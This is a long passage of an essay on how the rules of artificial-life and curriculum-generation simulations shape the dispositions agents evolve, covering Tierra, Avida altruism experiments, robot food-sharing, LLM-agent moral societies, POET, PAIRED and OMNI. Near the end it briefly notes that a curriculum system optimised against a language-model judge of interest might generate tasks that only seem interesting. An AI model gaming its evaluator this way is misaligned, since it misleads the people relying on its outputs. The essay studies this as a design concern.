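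They built a world called Chromaria to test such ideas. Its creatures are coloured shapes that travel in search of a place to plant themselves. When a creature tries to plant, the program sorts the pixels of its body and of the nearby ground into eight colours and compares the proportions. If the match is close enough, the creature stays there permanently and joins a queue of parents. The parents take turns reproducing, and the program never ranks them. The planted body becomes part of the ground, which gives later creatures new colours to match.

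Chromaria has no fitness function, and no line of its program names a colour that a creature should look for. Even so, three choices by Soros and Stanley favour some dispositions over others:

- **The test itself.** Creatures pass by matching the ground. If they had to contrast with it, selection would favour creatures that settled where they stood out.
- **The first colours.** At the start, a colourful border around the world is the only place where a creature can plant, so the earliest successful lineages have to suit that border.
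- **A waiting time.** Offspring start life on top of their parents, where planting at once could be an easy way to pass. Soros and Stanley cancel any attempt to plant in the first 25 time steps because they want creatures that travel.

The strictness of the pass mark also matters. Soros and colleagues ran Chromaria 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each, with a required match of 75, 87.5 or 95 percent or with no requirement. Evolution stagnated both when the pass mark was much too strict and when there was none. Between these extremes, the creatures diverged in an orderly way. Anyone who wants an open-ended run therefore has to find a suitable setting, which in most artificial worlds is hidden in other rules. Soros and colleagues regard survival on Earth as one such pass mark, since an organism has to live long enough to copy itself, and they think many others are possible.

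### Leaving selection to scarcity

In a third group of systems, individuals compete for something scarce, such as computer memory, and those that get enough of it leave copies. Designers write neither a score nor an explicit pass mark. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, calls this intrinsic selection and includes Norman Packard's 1988 model and Tom Ray's Tierra (1991) as examples. What counts as fit changes with the population, as it does in the worlds of Abrantes and colleagues.

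Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds programs that copy themselves. Ray wrote the first one by hand. The programs take turns running instructions, and random errors alter some of the programs. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, mostly oldest first. Programs that make certain mistakes, such as trying to write to memory they may not use, are deleted sooner.

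The length of a turn, the order of deletion and the list of mistakes do much to determine which programs spread, as a fitness function would. Suppose that every program runs 100 instructions per turn and needs ten instructions to copy each of its lines. A program of 80 lines then takes eight turns to copy itself and a program of 40 lines takes four, so selection favours short programs. If the designer gives longer programs proportionally longer turns, both take the same number of turns and the shorter program loses its advantage.

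Tierra is best known for its parasites, short programs that cannot reproduce alone and run a neighbour's copying code instead. Ray did not write any parasites, and their appearance is a good example of content independence. But Taylor traces them to specific features of Tierra and to the way Ray had written the first program, which made parasites very easy for evolution to find. If Ray had prevented programs from using each other's code, this kind of parasite could not have existed. Parasitism is a trait and not a value, because Tierra's programs do not evaluate anything, but it depends on the design as a value might.

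Some design choices matter much less than others. In *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, Pichler (2009) varied the rules of reproduction in one set of experiments and the density of food and obstacles in another. The diversity of the strategies that evolved was sensitive to the rules of reproduction but remarkably robust to changes in the environment, so it had some counterfactual independence from the designer's choice of environment. But two worlds with equally diverse strategies could still have different strategies, so the finding doesn't show that the environment had little effect on which strategies evolved.

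### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survival-only world much larger than earlier ones. Its biggest version has 1,024 by 1,024 squares and held more than 60,000 agents at a time, each with its own small neural network. The usual mathematical model of many agents in one world gives every agent a reward. The paper removes the reward and adds a function that lists which agents are alive and who their parents are. The agents also do not learn during their lives. Aaron Walsman, who led the work at Harvard, says in John's article *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026) that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

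The premise of the simple argument is therefore literally true of this system, but the designers still had to write rules for living and dying. An agent needs water, energy and biomass, which makes up its body. Every action uses some energy and water. Total biomass never changes, and energy grows slowly on any free biomass. An agent loses health when it runs out of supplies or another agent attacks it, and ageing also reduces its health at an increasing rate. When it dies, its supplies fall onto its square, where a killer can eat them. An agent can reproduce when it has collected enough biomass for a second body, and the offspring gets a slightly altered copy of the parent's network.

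#### Foraging far from water

In one series of runs, the world had a sea and a beach. Agents without a sense of direction strayed onto the beach, could not find the water again and died. Their bodies carried biomass out of the sea, so the sea could feed fewer agents. In one run on a grid of 256 by 256 squares, the last agent died after about 185,000 time steps.

Agents with a compass started out the same way, but in a similar run, some began walking inland after about 150,000 steps to eat what dead agents had left, then returning to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining and say it has emerged when the free biomass on land drops at least 10 percent below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times, for up to two million steps per run.

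| Squares per side | Mining with compass | Extinct with compass | Mining without compass | Extinct without compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Because each case had only four runs, the team also analysed 192 runs at two of the sizes. Mining emerged at about 35 times the rate when agents had a compass as when they had none, with a wide margin of error (14 to 89 times). It emerged at about six times the rate in worlds with 512 squares per side as in worlds with 128.

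The size of a single world affected whether mining emerged, even when the total area, and so the number of chances for a lucky mutation, was held constant. Bejjani and colleagues tested this by comparing three sets of runs with the same total area: 4 runs with 512 squares per side, 16 with 256 and 64 with 128. With a compass, mining emerged in every run at the largest size and in 15 of 16 at the middle size, but it was unreliable at the smallest, where many populations died out.

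Whether mining emerged also depended on the shape of the land. On an island or an isthmus, where an agent always reaches water by walking straight east or west, mining emerged in all eight runs with a compass. It emerged in five of eight around a lake or a channel, where no rule is that simple.

#### Fighting

In a second series, the whole world was ocean and agents could attack. Some agents could see the seven-by-seven patch of squares around them, and the others were blind. In the largest world, blind agents attacked 6.5 percent of the time and killed 0.24 agents per attack, while agents with vision attacked 1.5 percent of the time and killed 0.73 agents per attack. Agents with vision also found food more efficiently, and their world supported about 63,000 agents on average, compared with about 23,000 for blind agents. In tests on a smaller map, agents that could see only three by three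 squares behaved much like blind ones. The kill figures need some care because blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where almost any attack would hit someone.

The clearest evidence of the designers' influence is that they could make agents less aggressive by reducing the damage an attack does, even though nobody wrote a level of aggression into the agents. In the main experiments, an attack does 10 points of damage, which is the most health an agent can have, so every hit kills. When the team reduced the damage to 5 points, agents attacked considerably less often, and their attacks were less likely to kill. Populations grew, and agents spent more of their time moving and eating. Bejjani and colleagues explain that weaker attacks are less useful, so selection favours attacking less.

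Two other choices had little effect on mining. Starting with 128 agents or with 8,192 made no significant difference, because the population soon settled at about the number that the resources could support. Mining also emerged in at least three of four runs across a more than tenfold range of mutation rates. Mining therefore has counterfactual independence over a wide range for these two settings, and an account of the designer's influence should include these results alongside those on damage and sensors.

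The study measures behaviour, and its agents are too simple to show much about values. They have no memory, and no evaluation of outcomes separate from the network that picks their actions. If agents in such a world did evolve an evaluation, as Ackley and Littman's did, it would have to guide them towards behaviour that succeeds under the same rules about injury, food and age. The evaluation would probably depend on those rules too, but this study did not test that.

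### The reply that survival is nobody's preference

A defender of the simple argument can accept these results and still insist that survival differs from a score. On this view, a designer whose score counts worms has decided that worms matter, but one who builds a world with limited food has made no such decision. In any world of that kind, the lineages that last are the ones that were able to last, and no designer chose that principle or could switch it off. Bejjani and colleagues did not need to care whether their agents fought or foraged. Whatever the agents come to want would then be a response to the conditions of existence, as it is for animals, rather than an expression of anyone's wishes.

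Survival is not the designer's preference, and a survival-only world does remove one kind of influence, the direct statement of what the agents should achieve. But the principle that survivors survive holds in every world because it doesn't specify what agents must do to survive. Let R(b, d) be the average number of surviving offspring that an agent with behaviour b leaves in a world with design d. In every world, selection tends to favour the behaviour with the highest R. Nobody chooses that tendency, but the designer chooses d, and changing d can change which behaviour has the highest R.

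Suppose that an agent gains 6 units of energy per turn by foraging. An attack uses 2 units and, if it kills, yields the 20 units the victim was carrying. If half of all attacks kill, attacking gains 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 units on average, which is more than foraging. If the designer weakens attacks so that only a quarter kill, attacking gains 3 units on average, which is less than foraging. Both worlds select only for survival, but the designer's choice of attack strength determines whether fighters or foragers survive.

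The designer also decides how survival relates to reproduction, and therefore whether agents do better by preserving themselves or by putting everything into their offspring. In Bejjani and colleagues' system, agents die of old age however well they live, so a lineage that never reproduces is certain to disappear. Without that rule, an agent that stayed safe and had no offspring might last for the whole run. In Chromaria, a successful creature stops moving permanently and its descendants carry on. Pichler found that separating an individual's survival from its success in reproducing can open up more paths for evolution.

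The damage rule can be a value choice whether or not anyone wanted peaceful agents, so the defender can't rely on the fact that the designer may not care about the outcome. The villagers who threw scraps to their dogs had no temperament in mind either.

The reply is strongest for general dispositions, like the liking for net energy in the meadow, and much weaker for the specific ones that would make evolved agents interesting. In John's article, Walsman wonders what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus, and whether one could emerge in "a relatively small but well-designed environment" or only in one on the scale of a whole world. If the small environment is enough, researchers will probably find it by trying many sets of rules, and the octopus will depend a good deal on the set they choose.

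## The environment as a choice of values

The rules of a simulated world determine how agents feed themselves and what they can do to each other. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulated ocean, weaker attacks led to less aggressive agents. Other settings affect whether agents share, steal or cheat, and designers often choose those settings for unrelated reasons.

Biologists study much of this as altruism, which they define as behavior that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another individual's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that the definition doesn't depend on intentions, so even an insect can be an altruist.

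### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours altruism. Helping costs the helper c offspring and gives the recipient b extra offspring. A gene for helping can spread despite the cost because the recipient may carry a copy of it. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the recipient is to carry that copy than a random member of the population. It is 1 for a clone, 0.5 for a full sibling and 0 for a random stranger. Helping spreads when

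r × b > c

If an animal can give up one offspring to help a full sibling, r is 0.5 and c is 1. If the sibling gains three offspring, r times that gain is 1.5, which is more than c, so helping spreads. If the sibling gains only 1.5 offspring, the product is 0.75 and selection works against helping.

In a simulated world, all three quantities follow from the designer's choices. Rules about food, energy and injury determine b and c. Relatedness depends on how agents reproduce and which agents end up near each other.

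*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a world where agents compete for limited energy and can reshape the land, send messages and program robots. The agents reproduce asexually because it is hard to combine two neural networks into one. A child inherits all its parent's connection weights with small random changes, so their relatedness is close to 1, whereas with two parents it would be about 0.5. In the example above, helping a child would therefore spread at a benefit of 1.5 in the asexual world but not in the sexual one. Lu and colleagues did not test for altruism, so this is only a prediction, but it suggests that a decision made for technical convenience could also be a value choice.

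Biologists disagree about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a general version that is always true, an approximate version that assumes weak selection, and a special version that needs further restrictive assumptions. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends the theory behind the rule against recent calls to drop it from textbooks. A simulation can at least test the simple version, because the experimenter knows the true costs and benefits.

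### Robots that keep or share their food

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tests Hamilton's rule on simulated robots. Eight robots forage in an arena with eight food items, which they have to push to a white wall. Each robot has a neural network with 33 connection weights, each set by one gene. Two of the network's outputs drive the wheels, and the third determines whether the robot keeps the reward for an item or shares it. A kept item gives the robot c points. A shared item gives it nothing and splits b points equally among the other seven robots. Robots leave copies in proportion to their points.

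Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by choosing which robots were in each group. Groups of eight clones had a relatedness of 1, groups of eight randomly chosen robots had a relatedness of 0, and mixtures of clones gave values near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations for each combination over 500 generations.

The robots began with random genes and shared about half their items. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed near one half, but individual populations drifted to different levels. The rule therefore predicted when sharing would become common even though single mutations often had large effects and genes interacted, conditions that violate some of its usual assumptions.

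The robots' bodies, the arena and the task were the same in every population. Whether the robots evolved to share or to hoard depended on two reward values and on the make-up of the groups. At the lowest ratio of kept to shared value, 0.01, a shared item was worth a hundred times as much to the group as a kept one. Yet unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing, because a robot that kept its own items still received a part of whatever the others shared.

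A designer can also remove the reward for selfish behaviour. In an experiment described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it to the wall. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned a point for all ten members of the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots pushed the large ones together at some loss to themselves. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate.

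### Whom to help, and how much

Hamilton's rule gives the conditions under which selection favours helping, but an agent also needs a way to pick out whom to help. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) varied the ways of choosing a recipient that were available in Avida, a platform where self-copying programs compete for space. Each trial began with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself. Mutation could then add instructions for donating energy to a neighbour. A donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, which let the recipient run faster and copy itself sooner. Each program could donate at most 100 times.

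The team ran 50 trials for each set of instructions. When programs could donate to kin (a parent or offspring) or to a random neighbour, they evolved to make nearly 100 donations each to kin. When the team removed the kin instruction, selection worked against donating at random. The team then restored the kin instruction and added one for donating to any neighbour whose genome was at least about 85 percent the same, related or not. Programs used the new instruction about 90 times each and the kin instruction fewer than ten times. Robert Pennock, a member of the team, explains in MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic* that populations given this choice evolve to stop favouring relatives. Adding one instruction was enough to replace a preference for kin with a preference for similar genomes.

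Another instruction donated only to programs that had also used it. Biologists call a gene of this kind a green beard, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Clune and colleagues set how many donations a program had to make before it could receive any, trying thresholds of 1, 25, 50 and 100. Each time, the average number of donations rose to the threshold and hardly went beyond it, so the researchers had in effect chosen how generous the programs would become.

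The reason is that a program giving the bare minimum received as much as a more generous one. Clune and colleagues compare such programs to "falsebeards", cheats that carry the marker of an altruist without being equally altruistic. Cheating lost its advantage when the team added an instruction that donated only to programs that gave exactly as often as the donor. Donations then rose to nearly 100 without any set threshold. Whether this simple deception succeeds therefore depends on how much the designer lets agents detect about each other.

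The definition of kin can also matter for extreme sacrifice. In the Avida experiments of *Suicidal selection*, a program can evolve to destroy itself, which may benefit its kin. The experimenter sets how many genetic differences programs can have and still count as kin. If the limit is too high, cheats that lack the gene for self-destruction can benefit, and if it is too low, mutants that carry the gene miss out. Either way, self-sacrifice becomes less worthwhile.

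### Stealing, memory and reputation

Helping an unrelated agent can also benefit the helper if it gets something in return, but this seems to require at least some memory. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that could not remember the past evolved to help when paired with clones. When paired with random partners, they helped less often than they would have by accident had they been unable to see their partner.

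Memory alone may not be enough, however. Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, placed 200 agents on a grid of 900 squares. Each agent had five to seven inherited if-then rules that could make it wander, forage, steal or share. A theft took 25 units of health from another agent, and sharing gave away a quarter of the agent's own health. The researchers ran each society for 20,000 rounds and counted adult agents' actions in the last 5,000. The table shows the average percentages over 20 runs, with wandering left out.

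| Setting | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic world | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Weak children, built-in parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Weak children, no instinct, no stealing | 82.1 | Not possible | 15.5 |
| Memory of past dealings | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Reputation from gifts minus thefts | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| One gift earns a good name for life | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| One theft earns a bad name for life | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

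In the basic world, nearly half of all actions were thefts, and the society was stable. More food led to more stealing. Changing the grid size or the starting number of agents made no significant difference.

Spronck and Berendsen hoped that helpless children would make sharing evolve, but all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. They then gave agents a parental instinct, which made an agent share with its child if none of its rules applied. The societies survived, but almost no rules for sharing evolved, since the instinct already kept the children alive. (The table leaves out instinctive sharing.) Finally, they removed both the instinct and stealing, and filled every square with an agent at the start. Parents then evolved to share with their children, but only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and the figure of 15.5 percent describes only those 20.

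Memory reduced stealing but did not make the agents generous. Spronck and Berendsen suggest that the agents moved around too much and lived too briefly, at most 100 rounds, to meet the same partners often. If so, how useful a good memory is to an agent depends on the lifespan limit the designer set.

When the reputation rule gave an agent a bad name for life after one theft, stealing fell to less than half its original level, but agents evolved rules for robbing those with bad names. When one gift earned a good name for life, a little sharing evolved and stealing stayed common. The second rule would let an agent make one gift and then steal for the rest of its life without losing its good name, though Spronck and Berendsen do not report whether any did.

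### Evolving the motive itself

These experiments show what agents do, which may not reveal what they value. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) came closer to studying values in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, where they evolved part of the reward that agents learn from. The agents play one of two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them too fast ruins the orchard. In both games, agents can also give up a small amount of reward to fine each other.

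Each agent learns from

total reward = own reward + u(recent rewards of all five players)

The agent's own reward is its apples minus any penalties. The social term, u, is a small neural network whose weights evolve. When other agents do well, u can raise the agent's total reward, lower it, or leave it unchanged, and nobody specifies which.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of organizing the population:

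- **Random groups.** Each agent had its own social term, and evolution favoured agents that scored well individually. In Cleanup they did no better than agents without a social term, whose groups ended up with a total score of about zero. In Harvest they did moderately better. The social terms tended to evolve selfishly.
- **Groups of similar agents.** The program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and matched those of similar rank. With evolved social terms, these groups scored very highly. Without them, the matching made no difference.
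- **A shared social term.** All five players used the same social term, and evolution favoured terms that raised the group's total score. Even random groups then did as well as the matched ones.

The games were the same in each case, so the rules for forming groups and counting success determined whether the agents came to care about each other. With the shared term, the designers judged motives by the group's total, which largely explains why the evolved motives served the group.

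The same evolutionary procedure also produced different motives in the two games. In Cleanup, a simple liking for other players' rewards was enough. In Harvest, two parts of the social term opposed each other, and Wang and colleagues think agents needed this more complex motive to guard against others taking too many apples.

The results also depended on what agents could observe. The researchers assumed that every agent knew exactly what the others had earned. When the social term used what the others expected to earn instead, groups generally did worse. In Harvest, they also divided the apples less equally and fined each other more often.

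*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) builds a social motive directly into the reward, as Abrantes and colleagues did, by also counting the success of an agent's genes in its relatives.

Even the way a program converts scores into offspring can affect cooperation. In *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013) call this conversion a key component that researchers often neglect. For example, if a helper scores 9 and a cheat scores 10, and each reproduces in proportion to its score, the cheat's offspring make up about 53 percent of the next generation, but if only the top scorer reproduces, they make up all of it.

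### Moral dispositions among language-model agents

A more recent simulation uses agents that can talk, plan and judge each other. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, built a society of hunter-gatherers in which a language model plays every agent. Agents gather plants, hunt, have children, send messages, give away health, rob and fight. Each has one of four dispositions:

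- Universal agents help everyone and never harm anyone, even those who exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who would help them in return.
- Kin-focused agents care only about their family.
- Selfish agents want to survive and have many children, but do not look after them.

The researchers wrote these dispositions into the agents' instructions, and children inherit them unchanged, so the values have no content independence. Selection can only determine which of the four last. Each run began with two agents of each kind. The table shows how many runs still had living agents with each disposition after 80 steps. More than one disposition could survive in the same run.

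| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, two rounds of talk per step, visible dispositions | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk per step | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden dispositions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents, joined some group hunts and used the surplus for their own families. A large enough family could support itself. When food was scarce, agents could see who was uncooperative and avoided hunting with them. When agents could talk for only one round before a hunt, kin-focused agents often failed to get the firm commitments they wanted, while universal and reciprocal agents cooperated more readily.

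Hiding the dispositions helped universal agents, whose behaviour others rarely mistook for hostility. Reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged their partners. Kin-focused agents could pass as generally helpful until others noticed that only their relatives benefited, and this delay gave their families time to grow.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that wider moral concern generally leads to better evolutionary outcomes. The totals fit this, since universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. But kin-focused agents did best in the first setting, where reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. Kin-focused agents also dominated most runs of that setting with two other language models. With only four runs in each of the other settings, a difference between two survivals and three means very little. The clearest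 contrast is among kin-focused agents, which survived in six of the eight runs where food and talk were plentiful and in none of the eight where one of them was scarce.

An earlier version of the study, by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), reported example runs with an older language model, in which selfish agents took over when talk was limited. In the 2026 version, selfish agents survived in only one run out of four. The change could come from the model, the number of runs or something else in the set-up, so it would be unwise to generalize about selfishness from either result.

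The designers also built a world that favours cooperation. Killing an animal in one round usually takes about four hunters, and the designers included this in every agent's instructions. Agents must record in a memory form whether the winner of a hunt shared the food fairly and, if not, how they plan to retaliate. Zhou and colleagues describe the selfish agents' tendency to attack each other as emergent. No instruction singled out other selfish agents as targets, but the instructions did describe selfish agents as willing to lie, steal and fight. The human ideas about morality already in the language models are a separate influence.

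### Does cooperation pay almost everywhere?

One could object that these settings matter only in small, artificial worlds. A rich world will almost always contain tasks that agents do better together, relatives who live near each other and partners who meet again. On this view, cooperation would evolve under nearly any design.

Some tendency to cooperate probably does have counterfactual independence across a wide range of worlds. Clune and colleagues got much the same results when they changed the cost and benefit of a donation, provided the benefit was at least about three times the cost. Wilder and Stanley (2015) found in *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche* that altruism can keep appearing even if selection works strongly against it within every niche, because altruists allow more individuals to live in the same place, which makes their groups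 more likely to discover unoccupied niches. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruistic colonies reproduce more often and die less often than others.

The claim that cooperation evolves "almost everywhere" is still too strong. Waibel and colleagues' unrelated robots did not share even when sharing would have made them all far better off, and Spronck and Berendsen's thieves maintained a stable society for 20,000 rounds. In Wilder and Stanley's model, altruism does not develop in most populations when selection against it is very strong, though it still appears in a consistent fraction of species. A defender of the claim could reply that richer worlds would offer more ways to benefit from cooperation. That may be true, but nobody has tested it across a representative range of rich worlds.

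Even if some cooperation evolved in every world, the worlds could still differ in whom agents cooperate with, how much they give and who loses out as a result. A clan that shares everything and robs its neighbours is cooperative, and so is a society that feeds strangers. Most people would say the two have very different values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains how the difference could arise. If our ancestors rarely had the chance to waste help on outsiders, a general concern for others may have reduced their fitness less than a mechanism for telling people apart would have. If such chances were common, selection would have favoured more selective altruism.

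A small calculation shows how a designer could influence which values evolve. Agents meet relatives, with a relatedness of 0.5, and unrelated strangers. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, so by Hamilton's rule the net value of helping is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 for a relative and −1 for a stranger. An agent can learn to tell them apart, but this lowers its fitness by 0.1 per meeting.

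| Meetings with strangers | Help everyone | Help only relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| 10 percent | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 30 percent | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Below 10 percent, selection favours agents that help everyone, and above it, agents that help only their relatives. Relatives help each other in both cases, so a researcher who checked only whether cooperation had evolved would report the same result for each. If the designer makes agents faster, or removes a river that separated two groups, strangers may meet more often, and a population that helped everyone may evolve to help only relatives.

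## Curricula and the judgement of what is interesting

In the experiments on altruism and theft, people decided how much food a world held and who met whom. A designer can let a program make some of these decisions. Several systems now generate their own curriculum, which is the choice and order of tasks or worlds that agents meet during training. If the designer no longer picks the worlds, one might expect the designer's choices to stop affecting the agents through those worlds.

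### Tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. The agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world. POET starts with a single pair, a level course and a walker with a random neural network, and then repeats three steps:

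1. It makes new courses by slightly changing existing ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries out walkers on each other's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

At each time step, a walker earns

130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × force used by its joints

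A walker that falls loses 100 points, and its attempt ends. A course can produce new courses once its walker scores 200. POET admits a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, since a lower score suggests the course is too hard and a higher score suggests it is too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.

The courses became too hard to learn directly. When the team trained new walkers from scratch on three of them, the best scores in five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a walker needs 230 to succeed. These walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of the obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. POET's own walkers, which had the same reward, crossed the same courses and jumped the gap where the others stopped. The difference may reflect skill more than values, since a walker that can't jump is better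 off stopping. Even so, an observer who knew only the reward could not have predicted which disposition training would produce.

POET generates its own courses, but its designers wrote the score, set its limits of 50 and 300, and chose the five features that can vary (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness). Every course rewards moving forward, and no mutation can change that. Wang and colleagues recognize this limit and think that truly open-ended dynamics require the environments to change too, "including ultimately the reward function".

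### Regret

POET's designers set its limits on difficulty by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that does without such limits. The designer supplies an unfinished world, such as a maze without walls, and a program called the adversary fills in the rest. Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze, while an adversary trained to make the agent fail will wall off the goal, so the agent learns nothing.

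PAIRED therefore trains two agents in each maze. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison. The adversary earns the difference between their scores:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is the total reward an agent collects in that maze, with later rewards counting for less. Strictly speaking, regret compares an agent with the best possible agent, and the antagonist stands in for the latter. Suppose the adversary can choose between three mazes:

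| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding corridors | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the most reward from the winding corridors, which are hard for the protagonist but solvable. Once the protagonist also reaches 0.7 there, regret falls to zero and the adversary has to find something harder.

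Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people. In the two hardest, the protagonists reached the goal in 40 and 18 percent of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that was trained only to make them fail succeeded in 10 and 0 percent, and agents trained with randomly placed walls never succeeded in either maze.

Regret replaces POET's fixed limits with a comparison, so the designer has one fewer number to choose. Regret can adjust how hard a goal is to achieve, but somebody or something else still has to supply the goal, because regret is calculated from U, which is a sum of rewards. Suppose the designer rewards agents for picking up litter instead of reaching the goal. In the maze with the walled-off goal, the antagonist might now collect nine pieces and the protagonist four, for a regret of five. A maze that was useless for training goal-seekers would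 then be good for training litter-pickers. With no reward at all, both scores would be zero in every maze, and the adversary would have no basis for preferring one maze to another.

### Why endless novelty is not enough

In a large world, a program can also find endless tasks of the right difficulty that are not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is new and the agent can learn it, so a program that looks only for learnable novelty may never move on.

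People would notice if an agent were wasting its time, but it is hard to write down how they know. What counts as an innovation can depend on what someone needs. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) point out in *Open-endedness* that gears on a bicycle are impressive only if the world has hills and somebody cares about climbing them. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model what is interesting, because it has learned from the many things people write about what interests and bores them.

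They tested this in Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The list of tasks contained 15 that the researchers considered interesting, such as collecting wood, 90 that they considered boring, such as collecting wood several times over, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The program favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, a sign that it was learning. The language model GPT-3 then judged which tasks were interesting, and the program multiplied the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. The agent would therefore practise a boring task about a thousandth as often as an interesting one on which it was making equal progress.

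The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to complete at least 20 percent of the time. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| How the program chose tasks | All tasks | Interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's judgement clearly helped, even on the full list, but the researchers relied on their own judgement throughout. They labelled the tasks, gave the model examples of how to choose, and told it the aim was to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". They also changed the game so that agents no longer had to find food or deal with enemies to survive, and left sleeping and planting off the list.

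The experiment mainly shows that GPT-3's judgements match the researchers' view that repetition is dull. Most people would agree with that view, but a potter who has spent thirty years making the same bowl might not. A judge that valued mastery over variety would have sent the agent back to collect more wood.

In a second experiment, the list of tasks was open-ended. GPT-4 proposed new tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when the program added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress, and none when it picked tasks at random. GPT-4, rather than a researcher, chose the goal of slicing a potato and wrote it down before the agent pursued it, so the goal lacks content independence. The liking for plants that evolved in Ackley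 and Littman's world more plausibly has it.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a later system in which a language model writes whole environments as code. A second check compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones to judge whether it is interesting, which can mean novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. Calling a task "worthwhile" is explicitly a value judgement, and it affects which tasks the agents practise.

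Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to go wrong once a system optimises against it. The system might start producing tasks that only seem interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with human ratings, which would make the curriculum depend on human judgement for as long as it ran.

### Choosing worlds by how they look

Researchers can also use a model's judgement of what is interesting to choose the rules of a simulated world. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) do this with ASAL, the method they present in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. ASAL relies on CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of internet images and captions to match pictures with words. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists.

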